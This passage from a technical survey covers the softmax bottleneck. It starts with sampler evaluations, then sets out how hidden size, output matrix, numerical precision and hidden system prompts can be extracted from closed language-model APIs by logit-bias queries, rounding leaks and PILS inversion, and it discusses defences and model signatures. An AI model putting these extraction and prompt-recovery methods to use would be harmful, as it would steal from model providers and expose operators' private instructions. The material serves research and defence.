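Each gain is larger than the two reported margins of error combined. But eta sampling scored best at less strict settings than these, so the gains don't show that BA-η would help someone who can choose the setting.

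Human judges who compared pairs of continuations of the same passage did not clearly confirm the advantage at strict settings either. At an eta parameter of 0.002, they preferred BA-η in 43 per cent of pairs and eta sampling in 38 per cent, with the rest tied. At the much stricter 0.024, they preferred BA-η in 48 per cent and eta sampling in 47 per cent. They preferred strict BA-η to a more permissive version by 50 to 42 per cent, but they saw only one text from each method, so they couldn't judge variety.

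The best evidence that W itself helps is that GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score rose as Finlayson and colleagues added equations to the programme, even though they readjusted δ each time to keep the rejection rate on human text constant. They call this direct evidence that controlling for the bottleneck reduces errors.

I think this result shows only that W contains useful information about which tokens to reject. The rows of W also record which tokens are similar, and a sampler could use that similarity to reject "Sw" next to "Swift" whether or not a shortage of dimensions caused the error. Replacing the 20 directions from W with similarity information from another model would help distinguish between the two explanations.

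### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires the network to find the best hidden state in every context, which training achieves at best approximately. GPT-2 adds the same learned vector to every hidden state just before applying W. If training has reached a minimum, changing this vector can't reduce the loss, so the average row of W under the model's predictions equals the average row of the observed tokens over the whole training text. The two averages can still differ considerably in individual contexts.

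Even a small difference can invalidate the test. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.0017, as it does for "Hanson", when the true probability is zero and the other probabilities are in the right proportions. The model's average row is then wrong by only 0.0017 times the distance between that token's row and the average of the others. The test can confirm tokens this unlikely only if the network is accurate on that scale, which nobody has shown.

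The test also assumes that all errors come from the bottleneck. If a model spreads probability over unlikely tokens as a hedge, those tokens affect its average row, and BAT may treat this effect as evidence that they belong in the text.

The limit set by δ causes another difficulty, because the bottleneck can itself lead to large underestimates. In the uneven version of the king and woman example, where the four rows form a parallelogram, the distributions with the same average row are

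| | king | woman | queen | man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| One extreme (the true distribution) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Other extreme | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

and the mixtures of the two extremes. The true distribution gives "woman" ten times the model's probability, so the assumption holds only if exp(δ) is at least 10. BAT then accepts "king" and rejects the other three words. If exp(δ) is between about 1.11 and 10, BAT accepts "queen" and "man" and rejects "woman", which is exactly the wrong way round. In the evenly split version, the assumption requires exp(δ) to be at least 2, and BAT then rejects all four words.

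These failures are consistent with the theorem, but they show that a δ small enough to keep several words can rule out the true distribution when the bottleneck's error is large. In practice, δ needs tuning, as ordinary thresholds do.

### Later samplers that use embeddings

Several samplers from 2026 also use the geometry of token embeddings, but they treat nearby vectors as a sign of similar meaning. BAT instead uses W to find which true distributions could have led to the model's output.

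*Decoding in Geometry* (Yang, Dong and Sui, 2026) proposes CraEG, which lowers the probability of likely tokens whose embeddings are close together. The paper calls this closeness crowding. A small Qwen model made 960 attempts at 30 competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 34 per cent in the third of attempts with the least crowding and under 2 per cent in the third with the most. Harder problems might cause both crowding and mistakes, so this doesn't show that crowding causes the mistakes. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, CraEG raised average accuracy on three sets of problems by about half a percentage point over unrestricted sampling. The paper doesn't specify whether CraEG uses the input or the output embeddings.

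*Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (Gholami Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents Top-W, which uses the input embeddings, which some models share with the output layer. It chooses which tokens to keep by balancing their total probability, their entropy and how far the discarded probability must move to reach a kept token. In practice, a token's score rises with its probability and falls with its distance from the nearest token already kept. Top-W would therefore tend to favour "Sw", which BAT rejects, because it is close to "Swift". On average, Top-W took about 5 per cent longer than simpler samplers.

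*Beyond Truncation* (Xue, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes ME-Decoding, which starts with the most likely token and adds others only if they contribute enough probability that similar tokens don't already cover. The paper tests it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the results averaged over three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. P-less sampling adapts its threshold to the shape of the distribution but doesn't use embeddings.

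| Sampler | Uses embeddings | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Accuracy at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | No | 65.7% | 7.3% |
| P-less | No | 72.3% | 59.7% |
| Top-W | Yes | 71.4% | 69.4% |
| ME-Decoding | Yes | 73.4% | 72.1% |

At temperature 1, p-less sampling achieves most of the improvement over nucleus sampling without using embedding geometry. The embedding-based methods have a large advantage only at temperature 2, which few people would choose for mathematics. ME-Decoding's accuracy barely changes between the two temperatures, which suggests that it often keeps very few tokens. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much its choice of tokens improves accuracy.

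None of the main comparisons in these three papers includes BAT. No other direct comparison is known, nor is any later sampler that uses the condition Wᵀq = Wᵀp. The published scores can't show which approach is better, because the BAT experiments measured how closely GPT-2's open-ended text resembled human writing, while the newer samplers were tested largely on problems with a single correct answer.

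## Recovering hidden size and output space from an API

BAT sampling needs the output matrix W, which the provider of a closed model keeps secret. Customers reach such a model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts text and returns generated tokens, sometimes with a few log-probabilities. In early 2024, two research groups independently showed that this access was enough to work out a model's hidden size and output space.

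### Counting dimensions

Suppose an API user collects the full output distributions for many contexts and stacks their centred log-ratios (clrs) as the rows of a matrix. Each clr equals W̄h, where W̄ is the centred unembedding matrix and h is the hidden state, so the matrix has rank at most d, the hidden size.

Once the outsider has d linearly independent outputs, they form a basis for the d-dimensional output space, so every other output of the model is a weighted sum of them. The outsider does not need to know W or the hidden states to find this basis.

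An invented model with five tokens and a hidden size of two shows how this works. The table gives its clrs for four contexts.

| Hidden state | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.23 | 0.97 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −1.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.53 | 0.87 | −0.67 | −0.83 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1) | 1.76 | 1.84 | −1.30 | −1.20 | −1.10 |
| (1, −1) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.46 | −1.30 |

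An outsider would see only the last five columns. The third output is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. The stack therefore has rank 2 and only two nonzero singular values.

Rounding each entry to one decimal place breaks these exact relations. For token 1, the first two outputs become 1.2 and 0.5, which add up to 1.7, but the third becomes 1.8. The rank rises to 4, yet the singular values barely change:

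| Entries | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.13 | 1.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounded | 4.13 | 1.66 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The second singular value is still about 20 times the third, so the hidden size is easy to read off. The drop is visible only with more than d outputs. With the first two rows alone, the hidden size could be two or anything larger.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested the method on open models, whose hidden sizes anyone can check:

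| Model | Hidden size | Size recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The result for GPT-2 Small is too low because the method counts only the directions in which the hidden states vary noticeably. At ordinary precision, that model's hidden states vary in only 757 directions. At 64-bit precision they vary in all 768, but much less in about a dozen of them than in the rest.

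### Full distributions from a partial interface

The method needs log-probabilities for more than d tokens in each context, but OpenAI's API returned only the five highest. The API also let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. Developers use this bias to make particular words more or less likely.

A large enough bias brings any token into the top five, where the interface reports its log-probability. The bias distorts the reported values, but differences between log-probabilities are still differences between logits. If a user adds a bias B to token i and leaves a reference token r alone, then

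ℓᵢ − ℓᵣ = log p′ᵢ − log p′ᵣ − B

where p′ is the biased distribution. Suppose that with a bias of 20, token i has a log-probability of −0.1 and the reference has −2.4. The original difference is 2.3 − 20 = −17.7, so token i is normally about 49 million times less likely than the reference. Repeating this for the other tokens gives the full distribution.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson and colleagues estimated what this would cost for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096. The last column gives the price of 4,096 full outputs, which are enough to form a basis of the output space.

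| Information returned | Calls per full output | Price of output space |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen token only | 800,000 | $16,384 |
| Top five log-probabilities, fastest method | 20,000 | $410 |
| Top five, numerically stable method | 25,000 | $512 |
| Top five, inconsistent replies | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Top five, output space already known | 800 | – |

The fastest method biases all five reported tokens, which leads to severe rounding errors. The stable method reserves one of the five places for the unbiased reference token. The method in the fourth row accounts for OpenAI's API returning slightly different results for identical requests, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The calculation assumes four copies and keeps a second unbiased token in the list to identify which copy produced each result.

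The first row uses a method from *Language Model Inversion* (Morris et al., 2023). Even without log-probabilities, a user can search for the smallest bias that makes a token the model's first choice. This bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. The figure of 800,000 calls appears too low. A binary search for a bias between 0 and 100, accurate to within a millionth, takes about 27 steps per token. That makes 2.7 million calls, which would raise the price to about $54,000. The published figure matches a calculation with base-10 logarithms, which gives eight steps per token.

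The last row shows how much knowing the output space reduces the number of calls. In the invented model, suppose the first two entries of a new output are 1.93 and 1.07. Only twice the first row minus the second gives these entries, so the other three must be −0.59, 0.09 and −2.50. (A real interface gives differences between tokens instead of centred values, so the user would need to see one more token.) In general, about d entries determine all v, which reduces the number of calls by a factor of v/d. This factor is about 24 here and about 100 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. One person can compute the basis and share it with others. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the same redundancy to help recover hidden prompts.

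### The estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of the matrix of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Faulty outputs can only add dimensions, so the researchers treated this range as an upper limit and guessed that the hidden size was 4,096, a power of two.

The guess is plausible but goes well beyond the measurement. Each faulty output adds at most one dimension, so a hidden size of 4,096 would require at least 500 faulty outputs, or about one in twelve. Many models also have hidden sizes that are not powers of two, such as gpt-oss-20b, with 2,880. A hidden size of 4,608, which is 9 × 512, would fit the measurement with very few faulty outputs.

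Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that the model probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known transformers with a hidden size of 4,096 do. This inference is even less certain, since hidden size doesn't determine the number of layers. The model could also have had many more parameters in total if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

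### Five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that the hidden size they recovered for each was exactly right. This is much stronger evidence than the tests on open models, because the researchers did not know the sizes in advance.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
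| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the size is cheaper than recovering the matrix because it takes only slightly more than d tokens per context, rather than the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's confirmation doesn't show whether 4,096 was right, because OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo sizes, and Finlayson and colleagues measured a later version of the model.

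The paper's text claims that extracting the whole matrix worked for all five models. However, its results table gives errors only for ada and babbage, and marks this step as not carried out for the other three, to protect the weights.

The outputs also showed that ada and babbage apply LayerNorm just before W, rather than the main alternative, RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a hidden state's components, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a learned constant vector, which restores it. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. Subtracting the average output from every output cancels the constant vector, so the rank of the outputs falls by one with LayerNorm but not with RMSNorm. It fell by one for both models.

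### What the recovered matrix contains

The singular value decomposition that reveals d also gives d directions that span the output space. Written as columns, they form a v-by-d matrix equal to WG, where G is an unknown invertible d-by-d matrix. No set of outputs can reveal G by itself, because

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

A model with output matrix WG and hidden states G⁻¹h has the same logits as the original in every context. In the invented model, the columns of W̄ are the first two outputs in the table, but an outsider could just as well use the third and fourth.

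To check the result, Carlini and colleagues needed the true W. They found the G that brought the recovered matrix closest to W and measured the remaining difference. The typical error per entry was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For the open models, it was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

W has vd entries and G has d², so G has d/v times as many entries as W, or about 4 per cent for a model shaped like Olmo 3 7B. Several properties discussed in earlier sections don't depend on G. If a token's row lies in the convex hull of the other rows, or four rows form a parallelogram, the same is true after W is multiplied by G. As Finlayson and colleagues note, outsiders could therefore find unargmaxable tokens in a closed model. Outsiders could also use BAT sampling, since Wᵀq = Wᵀp holds exactly when GᵀWᵀq = GᵀWᵀp.

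The lengths of the rows and the angles between them depend on G, so we can't tell from the recovered matrix how strongly two tokens are entangled. The final normalisation confines a model's outputs to an ellipse, which in principle narrows G down to a rotation or reflection, but the calculation is impractical for large models.

The method reveals very little about the other layers. For each prompt, an outsider can compute G⁻¹h, the last hidden state in unknown coordinates, but cannot tell how the network computed it. The earlier layers are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to any of them. W alone cannot generate text, and it holds about 6 per cent of the parameters in Olmo 3 7B and usually a smaller share in larger models.

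Both groups considered the immediate harm small. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should consider leaving the leak open because it lets customers check which model they are using. Carlini and colleagues were more concerned about the precedent, since no one had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer before.

### Defences and their costs

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the method privately, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities. This also affected legitimate users. For example, a customer who sorts reviews by comparing the probabilities of three fixed labels can no longer use logit bias to make the API report a label that isn't among the most likely tokens.

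The change made extraction more expensive but didn't prevent it, because a bias still affects which token the model chooses. Carlini and colleagues improved on searching one token at a time by adjusting the biases of many tokens in the same query. The table compares the methods by average number of queries per logit and precision of the recovered logits.

| Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
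|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Chosen token only, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only, many at a time | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best method without log-probabilities needs about 15 times as many queries as the method with them, and it has little room for improvement. If a query can bias at most 300 tokens, the reply carries only about 8 bits. Even a perfect method would need about three queries per logit to reach 18 bits of precision, assuming that the logits are independent and spread evenly over a range of 100.

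Knowing the output space also weakens this defence, because someone with a basis for it needs to search for only about d logits per context instead of v. The basis stays valid until the provider changes W.

Removing logit bias would stop every method known to Finlayson and colleagues, but developers rely on it to make a model follow a required format or to imitate fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would keep one common use and still prevent extraction.

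The provider could instead limit the number of biased queries for each prompt, but it would then have to keep records of everyone's queries to recognise the same prompt across many accounts. Adding noise to the logits would make them less useful to all customers, and to be effective the noise must be larger than the rounding errors that models already tolerate. When Carlini and colleagues compressed LLaMA 7B's weights to 8 or 4 bits, they recovered the same hidden size from the same number of queries.

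Providers could also change the model. The mixtures and copying heads described earlier break the exact linear relation between outputs, but adding them usually requires training a new model. Hiding only the hidden size is easier. Carlini and colleagues added 256 columns of small weights to GPT-2 Small's W and used random numbers as their inputs, which made the model appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 with little effect on its predictions.

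### The constant that softmax hides

Probabilities stay the same when every logit increases by the same amount, so the 2024 methods can recover W̄ but not the average row of W. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding errors can reveal this average row, even if the API returns only the chosen token.

The effect arises because the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two. In one of the paper's examples, two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one case and 29.875 and 27.875 in another, which give identical probabilities. The example then adds a bias of 2 to the first token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second's.

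In the first case, the sums are 32 and slightly more than 32. Representable numbers are too far apart there to preserve the difference, so both sums round to 32 and the system's tie-breaking rule determines which token is chosen. In the second case, both sums are just below 32, where representable numbers are half as far apart, so the difference is preserved and the second token is chosen. If the tie-breaking rule favours the first token, the model's output shows which case applies.

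Chen and Gong used queries of this kind to recover the original logits from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, running on three common serving programs. The method succeeded on all 128 test inputs with each program. For a smaller model, with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64, they recovered W, including its average row, but only up to an unknown G.

The basic method assumes that repeating a prompt always produces identical logits. OpenAI's inconsistent replies in 2024 would have violated this assumption. For the defence, the provider only has to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every observed difference between such cases and did not change how random biases affected the chosen token.

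### Numerical precision from 20 log-probabilities

Log-probabilities can also reveal the number format of a model's logits. The method in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) needs only 20 log-probabilities from a single request and no logit bias. It relies on their shared normalising constant rather than the bottleneck, so it would work at any hidden size.

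Models often compute logits in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 65,536 possible values, to save time and memory. The software then subtracts the same normalising constant from every logit in 32-bit arithmetic, which hides the coarse spacing of the BF16 values. If adding a single constant to all 20 log-probabilities makes each one a valid BF16 number, the logits were almost certainly in BF16 or a coarser format.

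The web article *precision extraction* gives an example with log-probabilities of −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding 3.1374 to each gives, apart from rounding in the displayed figures, 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, which are all exact BF16 numbers. The method tries lower-precision formats first. A BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also being valid in a common 8-bit format, so 20 accidental matches would be extremely unlikely.

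| Models | Format detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | 32-bit |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions | BF16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | 32-bit |

For every model, at least 97 of 100 prompts gave the same answer. These results have no independent check, unlike the hidden sizes that OpenAI confirmed for Carlini and colleagues. The 32-bit results are less certain than the BF16 results because the method reports 32-bit whenever no coarser format fits. It would also report 32-bit if a provider rescaled BF16 logits in 32-bit arithmetic before the softmax. The format of the logits also doesn't show how the provider stores the weights or runs the other layers. Zhang and colleagues consider this a minor leak, and a little random noise in the reported values would prevent it.

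### Interfaces in 2026

Providers have increasingly stopped returning log-probabilities for their most capable models. The following table summarises the evidence by model.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | No | OpenAI's documentation, September 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Some, unreliably | Users' tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series | Yes | Survey, December 2025 |
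| Google's and Anthropic's frontier models | No | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
| xAI's models | Yes | Survey, December 2025 |
| Open-weight models from several families | Yes, from some hosts | Survey, December 2025 |

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Of the endpoints they could reach, 23 per cent returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. These included all available xAI models and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Some of these interfaces may have changed since then.

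*precision extraction* states that no current frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic exposes log-probabilities. OpenAI's change was more gradual than this suggests. In an undated forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and gave server errors when asked for more. One user later got a request for 20 to work with GPT-5.4.

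OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values of temperature and top-p. Removing the sampling controls may also help protect the model, since Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted sampling settings could leak logits. The changelog entries for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 don't mention log-probabilities. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, only warns that support for parameters can differ between models.

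For open-weight models, extraction is unnecessary because anyone can download W. For closed models such as GPT-4.1, 20 log-probabilities per context are not enough to find the hidden size unless the user can influence which tokens appear. Each new context supplies 20 numbers but adds d unknowns, the components of its hidden state. With d in the thousands, the unknowns always outnumber the data. The cheap methods of 2024 avoided this problem because logit bias let users see the log-probability of any token they chose.

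## Identifying models, updates and prompts from their outputs

A model's output space depends on W, and training gives almost every model a different W. Anyone who collects enough outputs to span this space can use it as a signature to check whether another output came from the same model.

### Distance from an output space

Suppose an investigator has a full output distribution from an unknown source and d independent outputs from a suspected model. To test whether the model produced the unknown output, the investigator takes the centred log-ratio of that output, uses least squares to find the closest weighted sum of the model's outputs, and measures the remaining distance, called the residual. If the output came from the model, the residual is zero apart from rounding errors. The investigator doesn't need to know the prompt.

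The invented five-token model from the previous section can produce (1.93, 1.07, −0.59, 0.09, −2.50). Swapping the values for tokens 3 and 4 gives (1.93, 1.07, 0.09, −0.59, −2.50). The closest point to this in the model's output space is (1.87, 1.10, −0.63, 0.00, −2.34), at a distance of 0.94, so the model cannot have produced the swapped version.

The test needs log-probabilities for at least d + 2 tokens. The log-probabilities of d + 1 tokens give only d independent differences, and a hidden state with d components can usually match any d differences.

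Output spaces rarely overlap because each occupies few of the available dimensions. Two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space share a line, but in four or more dimensions they usually meet only at the origin. Likewise, two unrelated output spaces share only the uniform distribution if 2d is at most v − 1, which holds for every model in the first section's table. For two random spaces with the dimensions of Olmo 3 7B, the residual would typically be about 98 per cent of the output's length. The output spaces of trained models resemble one another more than random spaces do, so their residuals can be smaller.

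Finlayson and colleagues tested one output from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model at training step 120,000. The output fitted the output space of that checkpoint, but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it or of similar models. One output from one small model can't establish an error rate, but the geometry gives good reason to expect similar results elsewhere if the log-probabilities are precise enough.

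A match identifies only W. If a developer fine-tunes the inner layers and leaves W unchanged, the new model has the same output space as the original.

### Detecting updates

Comparing outputs from different dates can therefore indicate which part of a model has changed. Finlayson and colleagues suggest these interpretations:

| Logits for the same prompt | Output space | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
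| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left W alone |
| Changed | Low-rank change | LoRA update |
| Changed | Changed | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by adding a product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If it changes W to W + AB, where A has r columns, an investigator would have to recover this structure from outputs collected before and after the update. Finlayson and colleagues left finding an efficient way to do this to future work.

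It may be enough to do a simpler check and measure the rank of the old and new outputs together. They all lie in the space spanned by the columns of W and A, so their combined rank is at most d + r. With a hidden size of 4,096 and r = 16, that limit is 4,112, whereas full fine-tuning could raise the rank to 8,192. However, LoRA often changes only the inner layers, which leaves the output space the same.

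The table also omits some possibilities. A provider that rounds W to fewer bits to save memory changes the output space without fine-tuning. An interface that gives slightly different results for identical requests, as OpenAI's did in 2024, can make the logits appear to change when there has been no update.

The same test could expose a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence, even if a hidden prompt disguises the model's behaviour. But slightly fine-tuning W would avoid detection, so a mismatch doesn't clear the company.

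### From a flat space to an ellipse

This signature is easy to forge. Any weighted sum of a model's outputs lies in its output space, so an outsider who has extracted a basis can construct new distributions that pass the test. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) build on work by Carlini and colleagues to propose a stricter test based on the normalisation just before W.

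Many models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector x by the root mean square of its components:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(ε + (1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ²)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Without it, every normalised vector would have length √d, so they would all lie on a sphere. The model then multiplies each component by a learned number, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and sometimes adds another, which shifts it. W then maps this ellipsoid into the output space.

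Suppose the five-token model scales every hidden state to length 1 and makes no further adjustment. It can then produce the hidden state (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, 1), which has length 1.41. The output for (1, 1) would pass the first test because it is the sum of two genuine outputs, but it lies off the ellipse. To detect this, the verifier converts the output back into a hidden state, undoes any stretch and shift, and checks that the length is 1.

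Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' output spaces, which forges the simpler signature. The model that produced an output was still the closest match by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

The ellipse can also reveal updates that leave the output space unchanged, such as a change to the learned scaling after normalisation. A constant temperature other than 1 enlarges or shrinks the ellipse, but a verifier can recognise this because every output then lies off the original ellipse by the same amount.

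### What it takes to recover the ellipse

To forge this signature by the known route, an outsider must work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. In d coordinates, the points on an ellipse satisfy

Σᵢ≤ⱼ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ Pᵢxᵢ = 1

This equation has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output gives one linear equation in them. Five outputs are enough when d = 2, but a hidden size of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million outputs. Each output also takes about d log-probabilities to describe, so the number of queries grows slightly faster than d³. The table gives estimates based on September 2025 prices.

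| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

The jump to $16 million comes mostly from the assumed price. At the price per query implied by the gpt-3.5-turbo row, the cost in the last row would be about $820,000.

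Solving the equations is a further obstacle, because the time grows as d⁶, so doubling the hidden size makes the calculation take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a 1-million-parameter model with a hidden size of 64, but slightly underestimated its dimensions because of ε. They also timed the calculation on 64 CPUs for ellipses with 8 to 256 dimensions. They estimate from these times that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they advise caution with this figure.

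The estimate applies to one algorithm on modest hardware. Solving 8.4 million ordinary linear equations takes about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and 560 terabytes of storage for the coefficients. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second could finish in minutes at full speed. Accuracy may be the harder problem, since the slower algorithm guarantees an ellipse, while noise can make these equations yield some other surface.

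With too few outputs, many different ellipses pass through all the known points, so the outputs don't determine any new point. With enough outputs, the only known way to generate a new point is to fit the ellipse first. Nobody has proved that there is no other way, so Finlayson and colleagues call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable.

An attacker can fake a text by reusing genuine outputs. The attacker collects distributions whose most likely tokens spell out the text and presents them in order. Each distribution passes the test, although the model never produced the text. A verifier could compare the distributions with a record of everything the provider has served, or check whether the later distributions are consistent with the earlier text.

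### Signatures without probabilities

The ranking of tokens by probability can also serve as a signature, because W makes most rankings impossible, as explained in the section on token rankings. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses linear programming to check whether a given W can produce an observed ranking.

In one experiment, a small Pythia model produced 100 full token rankings and was then trained for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of those rankings. Partial rankings can also distinguish models: in a test on Olmo 3, the order of the top 2,481 tokens was enough to show that a ranking from the base model could not have come from the instruction-tuned version.

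Finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This is the basis for calling the signature unforgeable, but the proof is about the hardest cases, and typical cases could be easier. The proof also doesn't rule out inventing a single ranking that passes the check without forging the matrix.

In an experiment with 128 tokens and 64 dimensions, gradient descent usually failed to fit more than 50 rankings. It succeeded in three of five attempts with 48 rankings, but none of the resulting matrices could produce any of 2,000 new rankings from the original matrix.

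Full rankings still leak an approximation of W. Tokens that rise and fall together in the rankings tend to have correlated logits, and the singular values of a matrix of rankings drop sharply after the d-th. Finlayson and colleagues suggest returning only the top d tokens. This would still reveal the hidden size. However, it should expose too little to recover W accurately and still be enough to distinguish all but nearly identical models.

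These results weaken one of the defences in the previous section, which was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A user can ban the most likely token, repeat the request to find the next one, and continue down the ranking. A limit of 300 bans would stop the user well before they had found the top d tokens of a large model.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Many services place hidden instructions before the user's text, and the model's output probabilities contain clues to those instructions. An earlier method, Logit2Text, trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from one full next-token distribution. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* introduces prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), which uses the distributions from many generation steps.

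This is practical for PILS because about d log-probabilities determine a whole distribution, as the previous section explained. PILS can therefore compress each step to about d numbers with no loss except rounding error. It uses d + 100 randomly chosen tokens because some rows of W are nearly dependent. For gpt-3.5-turbo, about 4,600 log-probabilities would replace 100,277, so 21 compressed steps would need fewer log-probabilities than one full distribution.

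The table shows how often each method recovered the exact prompt given to Llama 2 Chat. The inverters were trained on prompts like those in the first column. Output-to-prompt uses only generated text.

| Method | Instructions | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit2Text | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Logit2Text, tuned for this model | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Output-to-prompt | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
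| PILS, 1 step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With one step, PILS does about as well as Logit2Text on code and conversation, so most of its advantage comes from the additional steps. Later steps can reveal words that the first does not. In one example, the inverter recovered "afraid" from the prompt only when the model was about to write "fear".

PILS doesn't always recover the most prompts. For the base version of Llama 2, the best of a set of handwritten requests to repeat the prompt recovered 61.5 per cent of code prompts and 64.5 per cent of conversation prompts, while PILS recovered 48.1 and 35.4 per cent. Base models readily repeat their context, but the handwritten requests recovered no exact prompts from the chat version.

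System prompts, the hidden instructions that usually matter most to a provider, are much harder to recover. On two collections of system prompts, PILS achieved F1 scores of 38 and 34 out of 100. F1 measures partial recovery by combining the share of the prompt's tokens recovered with the share of guessed tokens that are correct. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44.

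An inverter also needs training on the model it attacks. When the researchers applied one trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, it scored 38 on instruction prompts, while output-to-prompt scored 61. Training used 2 million prompts with 16 steps each. For a closed model with a hidden size of 4,096, the queries alone would cost at least $160,000 at the 2024 prices in the previous section. Once trained, the inverter could attack each new prompt for well under a dollar. The attacker must also obtain log-probabilities for about d chosen tokens at every step. A provider could prevent this by removing logit bias.

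### Low rank across whole sequences

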